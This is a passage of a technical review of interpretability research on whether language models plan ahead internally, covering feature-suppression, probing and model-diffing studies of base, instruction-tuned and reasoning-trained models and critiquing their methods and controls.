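Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every position would take millions of runs per prompt. The researchers therefore began with the token the model was about to write and found the smallest set of features that recovered at least 60% of its prediction. This left 20,000 to 30,000 candidates. They discarded those that promoted no later token, grouped the rest by position and by the token they promoted (the target), and suppressed each group at several strengths. When a group passed, they worked backwards to find the earliest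 position where suppressing it still removed the target.

### Thirteen planned programs

The tasks came from MBPP, a set of 974 basic programming problems with tests to check the answers. The tuned model solved 120 of them, and Nainani and colleagues analysed the first 60. They were able to classify 24 of these, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

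In one planning task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. The tuned model wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Features promoting the "1" were already active before it wrote the comma after "marks", eight tokens earlier. With those features suppressed, it wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its tests.

Another task was to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. The tuned model wrote the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, which gives 35 for five layers. Just before it wrote the opening bracket, features were already promoting the "2" that appears about a dozen symbols later. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a function that called itself for n − 1 and added 1, which gives 5 instead of 35.

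The base model got this task wrong, writing 1 + 2(n − 1). It had features promoting "2" and others promoting a minus sign. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. They concluded that it had two competing plans and that tuning had helped the model settle on the right one. The correct and incorrect formulas diverge well before the minus sign, so the intervention did more than block one character. However, the incorrect formula also contains a "2", so the features for "2" are not clear evidence that the base model was planning the correct one.

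The base model failed differently when asked to write a program that finds the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits. Nainani and colleagues found no sign in it of the right plan, which is to sort the digits. It had features for "max" instead, and its program returned the largest single digit. The tuned model began by sorting the digits, and its features for "sort" were active before it wrote that line. Suppressing this plan led the tuned model to write the same wrong program as the base model.

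### Does tuning create plans or select them?

Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. The tetrahedral task supports the idea that tuning selects among plans the base model already has. The digits task fits this idea badly, because they found a plan in the tuned model that they could not find in the base model. They say the base model still planned in "many cases", but give no count.

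The tuned model's perfect score is no evidence of better planning, because the researchers chose only tasks it had solved. The base model's failures are more informative. All six were among the 13 planning tasks, which would happen only about 1.3% of the time if failures were spread at random over the 24 tasks. But the study did not match the planning tasks with the other 11 for difficulty, and they may have been harder. A task where the model has to choose between a formula and a tempting wrong method gives a weaker model more chances to fail.

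The choice of autoencoders also favours the conclusion. They were trained on the base model, so they might have been unable to represent a new planning feature created by tuning. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge a possible mismatch and cite earlier work suggesting that such autoencoders usually transfer to tuned models. However, autoencoders that transfer well overall could still miss the few new features that matter here.

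The tetrahedral example also has a problem. The researchers traced the plan for "2" to the first layer at the word "find", in the instruction to "find the nth tetrahedral number". The model reads from left to right, so at "find" it had not yet seen "tetrahedral" and could not have been planning that formula. The feature may encourage formulas in general, or strong suppression may push the model towards simpler code. The appendix adds to the doubt by listing the suppressed token as "1", which the study's own rules would exclude because it already appears in the prompt.

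Suppressing random features at the same strength would have helped to settle this, but the study reports no such control. The evidence for a plan to sort the digits is more convincing because the plan's features appeared in layer 17, after the model had read the whole task, although the plan's target was only two tokens away.

### Predicting a whole answer from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for plans covering a whole answer. They used base and tuned versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict six properties of the coming answer: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement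 would match the facts.

For the last four, the probes did better than chance in both base and tuned models. The probes for length and reasoning steps predicted the tuned models' answers well but the base models' answers only weakly. Dong and colleagues suggest that pretraining is enough for planning content and behaviour, but that planning the structure of an answer needs further reinforcement from tuning.

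However, the tuned models got an instruction while the base models got worked examples to imitate, so the difference may come partly from the prompts. Some of the properties are also predictable without a plan. A probe can predict a wrong answer by detecting that the question is difficult, or many steps by detecting that the problem is complicated. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the information they found affects the answer. Hanna and Ameisen ran that kind of test for the story animals and found little effect.

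Tuning also makes text more predictable, which could improve a probe's accuracy without any change in planning. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible tokens a model has to choose from at each step. If an answer has *N* tokens and the model's total uncertainty about it, or entropy, is *H*, then

branching factor = exp(H / N)

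A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. Tuning reduced this number by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. When an answer has fewer likely continuations, its length should be easier to predict. Dong and colleagues always had the model write its most probable token, so the answers involved no random sampling. But when a base model rates several tokens almost equally, a tiny difference can still change the rest of the answer, and a probe may not detect that difference.

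Yang and colleagues also made a base model much more predictable by starting its answer with a few words in the style of a tuned model, which resembles the effect of "Okay" on Olmo's mathematics scores. They hypothesise that tuning mostly steers a model onto paths it already had, and others make a similar claim about reasoning training. This gives some support for selection, though tuning may be selecting a style of answer with no plan behind it.

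An earlier paper, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), interpreted the same narrowing as a kind of planning. It found that models trained on human feedback reuse phrases across different answers to the same prompt, and proposed that these phrases act as "implicit blueprints" that keep long texts coherent. But a model with fewer plausible continuations would repeat itself more even without a blueprint, so the repeated phrases don't show that it had one before it started writing.

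### Evidence from larger models

Nainani and colleagues intended to extend their test to larger Gemma models. The study closest to a replication is by Maar and colleagues, who used a different test but covered larger models, all but one in both base and tuned versions. Steering at the line break worked in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This is better evidence that models learn to plan before instruction tuning than anything in the Gemma-2-2B study, because the steering vectors came from each model's own activations rather than from a shared set of features.

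Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on the planning measures used by Maar and colleagues, who suggest that typical post-training may boost planning. The tuned models were also better at rhyming, and every planning measure rose with rhyming ability. Some of the apparent gain in planning may therefore be a gain in rhyming, or in understanding that the task calls for a rhyme.

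Hanna and Ameisen also gave their article and animal-counting tasks to the base versions of the Qwen-3 models, and neither version was consistently better. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the tuned models were much better at choosing "is", although the base models could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and the counting task involves arithmetic, which tuning emphasises. They compared only the models' outputs here, not their internal features. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the tuned models can reason at length before answering, a mode the researchers switched off for the counting task.

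These studies make it likely that base models do some planning and that tuning makes that planning more reliable on some tasks. They don't settle whether tuning also creates new kinds of plans.

### Extending the test to long-horizon training

Instruction tuning does not reward a model for an early action that helps only a hundred tool calls later. Even if researchers firmly established that instruction tuning creates no new plans, they still would not know what long-horizon training does. To include long-horizon training in the comparison, they would need a third version of the same model, trained further by reinforcement learning on long tasks.

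Researchers would have to choose the tasks without regard to which version solves them, give all three versions the same prompts, and use a feature dictionary that covers activations from all three. If a feature for a distant action then appeared only in the third version, and suppressing it disrupted the steps leading to that action, this would be evidence that training had created a plan. If the same feature was already present in the base model but had less influence, selection would be the better explanation. The comparison would also need controls with random features and a check like Ma and Rui's, which replaced hidden states with zeros.

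The study would also need more tasks. With 7 successes out of 13, the 95% confidence interval for the base model's success rate runs from about 29% to 77%. Narrowing it to about plus or minus ten percentage points would take roughly 100 planning tasks, but Nainani and colleagues found only 13 among 60 solved problems.

The experiments on short functions took about 250 GPU-hours, nearly all of them spent suppressing groups of features and regenerating the text. An agent's transcript is far too long to test this way at every position. Researchers could instead test a few decisions, such as which file the agent opens first, and look for features representing the edit it eventually makes, but they would need a method that does more than rank single tokens.

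## Probing how far ahead reasoning models plan

A reasoning-trained model may write thousands of words before it answers, which leaves far more room for planning than a couplet or a short function. If the model plans this reasoning internally, its hidden states near the start should contain information about what comes later, such as its final answer. Researchers look for that information by training probes on hidden states from the reasoning.

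### The Tele-Lens probe

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, ran a broad test of this kind. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes the hidden state h at one token and one layer and turns it into a prediction:

prediction = softmax(GELU((h + e) A) B L)

The matrix A compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers, GELU is a simple nonlinear function, and B expands the result again. L is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Xu and colleagues trained A, B and e, which sets how many tokens ahead to look, but not L.

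They trained separate probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. The length probe replaces L with a layer that outputs a single number. The final answer had to be a single token, so they turned the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions.

Three of the 12 tasks call for a mechanical procedure. In Parity, the model determines whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string. In Cycle, it gets a list of arrows between points and determines whether a path leads from one point to another. In Subsum, it works out the largest sum it can make from a list of numbers without using any two that are next to each other, and gives the last digit of that sum. Five more tasks involve mathematics or logic (GSM8K, MATH, AIME, MuSR and ZebraLogic), and four mainly test knowledge or reading (CommonsenseQA, MMLU, QuALITY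 and GPQA).

Xu and colleagues probed Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning-trained model, and a second model they made by applying GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with no thinking mode. They trained the second model on 48,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and gave one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. After training, it solved 98.3% of Parity problems, against 80.9% for Qwen3-32B, and its reasoning was about a quarter as long. Because it had practised the tasks and reasoned more decisively, they treat its planning horizon as an upper bound for these tasks.

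### Counting sevens

In one of the Parity problems, Qwen3-32B has to say whether the string 71270777577717 contains an even or odd number of 7s. It counts them in writing, one digit at a time. After 13 digits it has counted eight 7s, and the last digit is another 7, which makes nine, so the answer is "odd". Because the whole string is in the prompt, a network that looked just one digit ahead at that point could already represent "odd".

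Xu and colleagues measured the probability that the probe gave to the final answer as the written count neared its end.

| Point in the count | 7B model after GRPO | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The hidden state could still contain the running count despite the 0.51 score. In the examples that Xu and colleagues print, the target digit makes up roughly half the string, so the next digit is about as likely to change the answer as to leave it alone. Even a probe that read the running count perfectly would therefore score about 50%. The table does suggest that neither model looks even one digit ahead. Similarly, on Cycle, the probe could read the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or gone all the way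 round a cycle.

The other two kinds of probe also found little foresight. In the 7B model, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, but less often for later tokens. The text stayed predictable for longer only in tasks with a repetitive written procedure, such as Parity and Cycle. Early hidden states predicted the length of the reasoning well for Parity and Subsum, but in those tasks longer inputs take longer to work through. The predictions were poor for Cycle, where the length depends on how far apart the two points are, which can't be inferred from the size of the input.

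### A level, with no starting point

Xu and colleagues report no probes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from before GRPO, so their study can't show how much of the planning they detected came from training. On Parity, the trained model's hidden states held no readable answer until the count was finished, so GRPO did not make the answer readable any earlier. Where the probes did find something, as with later tokens, the model may already have had the ability before GRPO.

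The 7B model's later tokens were much easier to predict than Qwen3-32B's, especially in the structured tasks. Without a pre-GRPO baseline, this doesn't establish that GRPO on a task lengthens the planning horizon. The two models also differ in size, generation and training, and the 7B model writes its Parity and Cycle reasoning in a short, fixed format that is easier to predict anyway. A fairer test would run the 7B model from before and after GRPO over the same written reasoning and compare the probes.

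The training horizon was also short by agent standards. Each attempt was a single response of at most 4,096 tokens, with no tools or feedback from an environment. Even a clean before-and-after comparison would have been better evidence about reasoning training than about long agentic training.

### Early guesses at the answer

On easier questions, such as those in CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the probes could detect an answer much sooner, and their accuracy on Qwen3-32B rose sharply near the start of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested whether this was useful by stopping the model after five tokens whenever the probe was confident and having it answer directly. This cut the reasoning short on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems, and lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points averaged over all the tasks.

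Several studies from 2025 had already found such signals and drawn bolder conclusions. Xu and colleagues cite Sheng and colleagues, who concluded that models largely plan their reasoning before they start writing, and Afzal and colleagues, who predicted from early hidden states whether the reasoning would succeed. The earlier work by Dong and colleagues on planning whole answers is another example.

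The choice of task accounts for much of this disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows its effect within a single model, DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, a probe could identify the final answer far better than chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually. Some of that difference may arise because the researchers trained the probes on MMLU and then applied them to GPQA-Diamond. Still, the difference matches what Xu and colleagues found across their tasks.

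*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) went further by removing surface clues that might allow an early guess. Its puzzles mention each candidate answer once, in the same role and in a random place. The models wrote a short rationale on request, with their thinking mode off. Before the rationale began, a probe for the final answer scored 0.178, about the same as chance (0.180).

Task choice doesn't explain everything, though, because some probes may not measure what their designers intended. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), Bulut found that a probe for whether an answer will be correct looked strong across a mixture of problems but fell to near chance when comparing attempts at the same problem, so it was largely detecting difficulty. A probe for a yes-or-no answer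 might only detect that the model favours option A, so *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) randomly assigns yes and no to the letters.

Another possible confound is that a probe detects the word the model is about to write rather than the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates the two by probing just before the model names a wrong candidate, when the next name differs from the final answer. The late jump in the Parity results could partly reflect the next few words, since a model that has just counted the last digit is about to write "even" or "odd".

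### Why a guess is not a plan

Once a model has read a question, its hidden state can contain a likely answer without containing any of the argument the model goes on to write. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks what trees were more likely to do in a drought, and the options include "burn" and "grow tall". A model can associate drought with burning as soon as it reads this. Xu and colleagues found that on almost all tasks, the early guess was less accurate than the answer Qwen3-32B gave with thinking switched off. They call the early guess a coarse gist rather than a product of planned reasoning.

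A model may also plan how to solve a problem before it has computed the answer, which weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that models have a "myopic horizon". Someone about to count the 7s in a long string can plan to go through the digits and keep a tally without knowing what the total will be. The study's answer probe would miss a plan like this. Its token probe could detect parts of the plan, but it covers only the next eight tokens, while a written count can run to hundreds. The Parity result therefore shows that the model cannot predict the outcome of a computation it has not done yet, but the study provides less evidence about whether the model has already planned how to do it.

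Xu and colleagues' probe also reads one token position at a time, so it could miss a plan spread over several. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to predict later hidden states in their small models. The errors were similar at every distance, so the probes gave no clear picture of planning, although a mutual information measure did find a pattern. A weak probe result may therefore reflect the probe's limits rather than a lack of planning in the model.

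An early guess also does not necessarily shape the reasoning that follows. If a model forms a guess while reading the question and then solves the problem from scratch, the guess will often match the final answer simply because both are correct.

### False first steps

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) proposes that planning looks short-sighted partly because of when researchers measure it. A prompt written by a person differs from the text a model would produce itself, so the model is unsure at first how to continue and starts with a plan based on its general expectations. As its own output accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and the plan settles. An early plan would then predict later text badly because the model has since changed it.

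Yan and colleagues tested this on two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model wrote 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random British adults, and repeated this from 69 different starting heights. At each comma, the researchers fitted a regression to predict the number eight tokens later (the third number ahead) from the hidden state. Near the end of the list, the hidden states accounted for almost 80% of the variation in that number for Llama and nearly all of it for Qwen, up from much lower values at the start.

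This is weak evidence that planning strengthened. The models always wrote their most probable token, and a model that does so for 60 numbers may slip into a repeating pattern. The third number ahead would then follow from the numbers already written, and could be predicted from the hidden state even if the model had no plan. Yan and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking for independent guesses, but the models may not have produced them. They also fitted thousands of hidden-state dimensions to only 69 sequences at each position and describe no test on held-out sequences, so some of the fit may be spurious.

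In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked for more. Llama's first number was often too low. For example, it averaged about −2 when the true mean was 10. When they gave Llama 64 of its own numbers instead, the average rose to 9.4. This fits their account, but Qwen's first numbers did not differ significantly between the two conditions for any of the seven means they tried.

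They acknowledge that free text may behave differently. In Xu and colleagues' Parity results, by contrast, the answer stayed unreadable through almost the entire count, however much the model had written. The study still gives reason for caution when comparing models, because reasoning training makes models write more. A probe placed halfway through each model's reasoning would therefore come after far more self-written text in the trained model. If measured planning rises with the amount of such text, the trained model would seem to plan better even if training had not changed its planning.

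### The next tool call

Most probes of agents' decisions concern only the next action. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool or reply without one. Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe could predict the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

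They then steered the models by adding or subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of case. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

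This shows that the direction they found affects the decision, but not that the model had decided before it started reasoning. They applied the vector throughout the response, so it may have changed the decision late. The early signal could also be a reaction to the request's wording. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that changing a single verb, such as "write" to "discuss", reliably reversed the decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe can detect that a tool is needed even when the agent fails to call one. In those cases the information cannot be the model's plan, because the model doesn't act on it.

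*SPORK* (2026) forced Qwen3-32B to call a tool right after its first token, then compared this call with the one it made after reasoning normally. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, the forced call named the same tool 98.3% of the time but had exactly the same arguments only 7.6% of the time. Forcing the call 80% of the way through the reasoning raised the match on arguments to 61.0%, and forcing it at the end raised the match to 97.5%. This suggests that the model starts with a rough plan and works out the details as it reasons. However, the 98.3% may partly reflect the available tools, because an agent that nearly always begins with a web search is easy to predict. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the call forced after the first token named the same tool 74.6% of the time.

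### Across an agent's turns

No published study appears to have tested whether the hidden states of a model trained as an agent predict a particular tool call several turns later. The closest studies predict either simple moves or general outcomes.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning-trained GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal, one step at a time. They trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves together from three hidden states. The decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time using states from before the reasoning and 66.5% using states from after it. But it was better at predicting the next five moves in the right order using the states from before the reasoning, with 7.3% accuracy. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning sharpens information about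 the next move at the expense of the longer route.

Arghal and colleagues compare the 7.3% with random guessing among four directions, which would succeed about 0.1% of the time. That baseline is too easy to beat, because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction. A hidden state that showed only roughly where the goal was could let the decoder guess several moves in a row correctly. When they replaced hidden states at single layers in some of the same positions, the agent's choices did not change, so it isn't clear that the agent uses this information.

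*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports a much longer horizon in real repositories. The researchers collected 22,714 runs, with a median length of 52 steps, by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on bug-fixing and similar tasks. Linear probes on the hidden states predicted whether the program would pass its tests a given number of steps later. For Laguna on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks, the AUC was about 0.77 for the current program, 0.55 at 25 steps ahead and 0.52 at 50. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the corresponding values were about 0.82, 0.65 and 0.60. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents anticipate edits up to roughly 25 steps before making them.

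Two simpler explanations are possible. A program's label can change only when the program is edited, and the median run contained only two edits, so the program is often unchanged ten steps later. A probe that read only the current state would therefore appear to predict future labels, and its accuracy would fall with distance, as the reported accuracy does. The probes may also detect task difficulty, which would help explain why their accuracy stays slightly above chance even at 50 steps. Silva and colleagues used separate tasks for training and testing, but a probe can learn signs of difficulty that carry over to new tasks.

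Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked for the effect of task difficulty using runs from the same dataset, which includes ten attempts at each task. They illustrated the problem with two tasks, one that an agent solved nine times out of ten and one that it solved once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate gets an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. They then trained probes on hidden states from the first ten turns and scored them only on how well they made that distinction. The average AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen3.6, barely better than guessing. For Laguna, they could rule out values of about 0.554 or more.

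These probes predicted the final result from early turns, while Silva and colleagues predicted the program's state at various distances, so the second study does not directly refute the first. But it makes a 25-step planning horizon much less convincing. To support such a horizon, a probe would have to distinguish attempts at the same task at points where the agent is about to change whether the program works. Even that probe would predict only whether an edit succeeds, and an agent could be on course for a successful edit without representing what the edit will be. Silva and colleagues also ran no causal interventions and did not probe either model at an earlier stage of training, so their results cannot show whether reinforcement learning lengthened the horizon.

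## Comparing models' internals before and after reasoning training

To learn what reasoning training changed inside a model, researchers compare the trained model's computations with those of its base model, a method called model diffing. Probing the trained model alone cannot show what changed. If training has deepened internal planning, the trained model should represent later steps, such as the method it will try next, in a way that the base model does not.

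There are four main methods. A crosscoder is a network that learns a single set of features for both models. It reads their hidden states together and rebuilds each one, with a separate vector per feature for each model. The sizes of the two vectors show which model a feature belongs to:

trained model's share = size in trained model / (size in base model + size in trained model)

In a crosscoder, a share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means that only the trained model does. A transcoder adapter keeps the base model's computation and learns only the additions needed to reproduce the trained model. Steering adds vectors to the base model's hidden states to test how much of the trained model's behaviour appears. Token swapping leaves the hidden states alone and lets the trained model choose some of the tokens. Crosscoders and adapters produce features that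 researchers can inspect, while steering and token swapping measure how small a change can raise the base model's scores.

### Steering a base model towards its trained version

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) compares nine pairs of base and reasoning-trained models. Four of the trained models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, learned through reinforcement learning alone. Another four learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B learned first from demonstrations and then through reinforcement learning.

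The researchers first sorted the trained model's sentences. They averaged its hidden states over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, with only 5 to 15 features to describe all the reasoning. Each feature stood for a kind of step, like checking an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.

Next they built a vector for each kind of step. They fed the trained model's solutions to the base model and noted where the base model would have chosen a different token. They then adjusted the vectors so that adding the right one to the base model's hidden state, a little over a third of the way through its layers, made the trained model's token more likely. A second small network set how strongly the vector was applied.

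In the test, the base model wrote the solution. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's hidden state determined the kind of step, and the matching vector steered the base model towards it. Venhoff and colleagues call this combination a hybrid, and they measure how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

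For example, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% and ORZ-32B scored 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering 20.7 points, or 60%, of the 34.7-point gap.

| Trained model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| ORZ-7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| ORZ-32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |
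| R1-Distill-32B | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Recovery averaged about 76% for the four ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but this matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included; the four purely distilled models average about 8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They add that the low figures for distilled models could also reflect a failure to find good vectors.

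The hybrid steered only 5–12% of tokens for the ORZ models, but its performance depended on which vectors it used. In tests on the 1.5B and 32B models, picking the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the hybrid perform worse than the base model.

This is good evidence for selection, but the average combines very different results for small and large models. On the harder problems, the hybrid recovered only about half of what the 7B and 32B models had gained, and the other half could come from almost anything, including planning.

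The other qualification is that the timing of steps may itself depend on a plan. The hybrid takes its timing from the trained model's hidden states. If those states encoded an early plan to count all the cases and subtract the overlaps, that plan could influence when the hybrid runs a check or sets a new subgoal. But the signal distinguishes at most 15 kinds of step, so it can't carry much of the plan. It can prompt the base model to set a subgoal but can't specify which one. The part of the gain that the hybrid recovers therefore doesn't require a detailed plan from the trained model.

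### Swapping single tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a simpler intervention. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME competition. Both the base model and the trained model then read the same unfinished solution at every step. The base model wrote the next token unless the two models' top choices differed, in which case the researchers used the trained model's choice.

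The trained model supplied about 4.5% of each response on average. The swaps raised the share of correct first attempts from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model on its own. They recovered 90.5% of the trained model's improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. They made responses nearly twice as long as the base model's, close to the trained model's usual length.

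Every one of these responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When the researchers forced the base model to start with that word and let it write the rest, it got 13.2% right, accounting for 35% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore came from later swaps. In the earlier experiment with Olmo-3-7B, starting with "Okay" matched the effect of reinforcement learning, but that result doesn't fully carry over to this model and these harder problems.

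Those later swaps did more than make the base model less random. In another condition, the base model began with "Alright" and used its own top choice wherever the two models disagreed. It got 14.7% right, compared with 18.4% when it used the trained model's choices instead.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest version of selection, in which training only makes the base model's most likely answers more likely. They used power sampling, which samples whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. Across three pairs of models, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training on MATH-500. On AIME, it did not consistently beat ordinary sampling. If reinforcement learning selects among existing abilities, that selection must depend on the problem and the point reached in the solution.

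### Are the swapped tokens choices of plan?

The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied roughly 250 tokens, or a few per cent, of each. This would be enough to change the method several times.

Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. They classified 9,099 swaps that changed the text. About 75% affected ordinary content words, often paraphrasing them, and 12% affected the formatting of formulas. Openings, the prefix "Re" and pause words such as "Wait" together made up only 2.6%. Swaps occurred throughout the responses but were somewhat more frequent near the start, with 26% in the first fifth.

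Some of the words the trained model supplied look like decisions. In one solution, the base model had added two numbers to get 809, and the trained model supplied "Wait". The base model then wrote that it needed to make sure it was not double-counting. But this decision to check came after the calculation, and there is no sign that either model had planned it earlier.

Inserting such words by rule did not help. When the researchers inserted "Wait" at points where the trained model often used it, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The benefit evidently depends on choosing the right word for the situation.

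The classification can't show how many swaps choose a plan, because a word's type is a poor guide to its consequences. Changing "add" to "subtract" and changing "big" to "large" both affect content words, but only the first change is likely to alter the method. The researchers also made all the swaps together, so it isn't clear which ones raised accuracy. A more direct test would be to change a single token, have the base model finish the solution many times, and check whether it uses a different method than it does after the token it would have chosen itself.

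Even if swapping tokens clearly changed the method, it would not show where the plan was. At each swap, the trained model has read the whole solution so far and computed its own hidden states for it. Those states could hold a plan that influences the base model through a few words, or the trained model could equally be responding to the last line. Token swapping shows where the two models' next-token predictions differ, but not how far ahead the trained model was planning.

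### Features for hesitation

Looking at features can help to tell a plan from a reaction. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied what changed when DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 7-billion-parameter model. Besides attention, each layer of a Transformer has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token position separately. Hu and colleagues kept the trained model's attention but went back to the base model's MLPs, and added an adapter to each:

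new MLP output = base model's MLP output + adapter's output

They trained the adapters to reproduce the trained model's hidden states and predictions with as few active features as possible. They then used a language model to sort the roughly 229,000 features by the text that activated them. About 48% were ordinary language features, such as those for punctuation or common words. Another 37% responded to technical content, and only 9% were directly related to reasoning.

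Some of the reasoning features promote words such as "Wait". Others respond to particular phrases or to a stage of the reasoning, such as revisiting an assumption. None of the types Hu and colleagues describe represents a later step. The stage features come closest, but they detect what the model is currently doing.

Hu and colleagues also traced why the model writes "Wait". In one problem, the model had correctly calculated a sum as 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". If the new features had been checking the result, the number 70 should have influenced them, but the researchers found no meaningful influence. The features that promoted "Wait" depended mostly on the base model's own computation and on features that respond to formatting in the prompt. The hesitation therefore looks more like a reflex than a planned check, though the base model's MLPs may do some checking that this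 method doesn't show.

Hu and colleagues linked the behaviour, the most conspicuous difference between the two models, to about 5,600 features (2.5% of the total). Removing these features from the adapters cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved response length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025.

These results come from a distilled model, so they don't show what reinforcement learning does. They also don't explain changes to attention, which is important for planning. In the couplet experiments, attention heads carried the rhyme from the end of one line to the next in Gemma-3-27B. If training had taught a model to store a plan and retrieve it later, much of the change could be in attention, which the adapters don't cover. However, Hu and colleagues found that the trained attention produced little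 reasoning when combined with the base model's MLPs, so attention alone can't account for the behaviour.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, came closer to finding features for what happens next. They trained a crosscoder on another distilled R1 model (8 billion parameters) and its base model. From the crosscoder's 32,768 features, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. They then amplified or reversed each one just before the model wrote "wait" in a solution to the simple problem of finding three primes that add up to 100.

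Depending on which feature the researchers steered, the model went back to its first approach, recalled loosely related facts, expressed doubt or wrapped up with an answer. The features can therefore influence what kind of step the model takes next, but this doesn't show that the model had already decided on that step, because the researchers kept steering at every token. Steering a feature that meant "start again" at every token would have the same effect whether or not the model had planned to start again. The published examples also come from a single prompt. When the researchers steered four features on 100 MATH500 problems, accuracy stayed near its usual 81% for three and fell to 61% for the other.

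### Features that reinforcement learning strengthens

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, better isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by training two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics data, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating worked solutions. They did this for Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, then used crosscoders to compare each trained copy with its base model.

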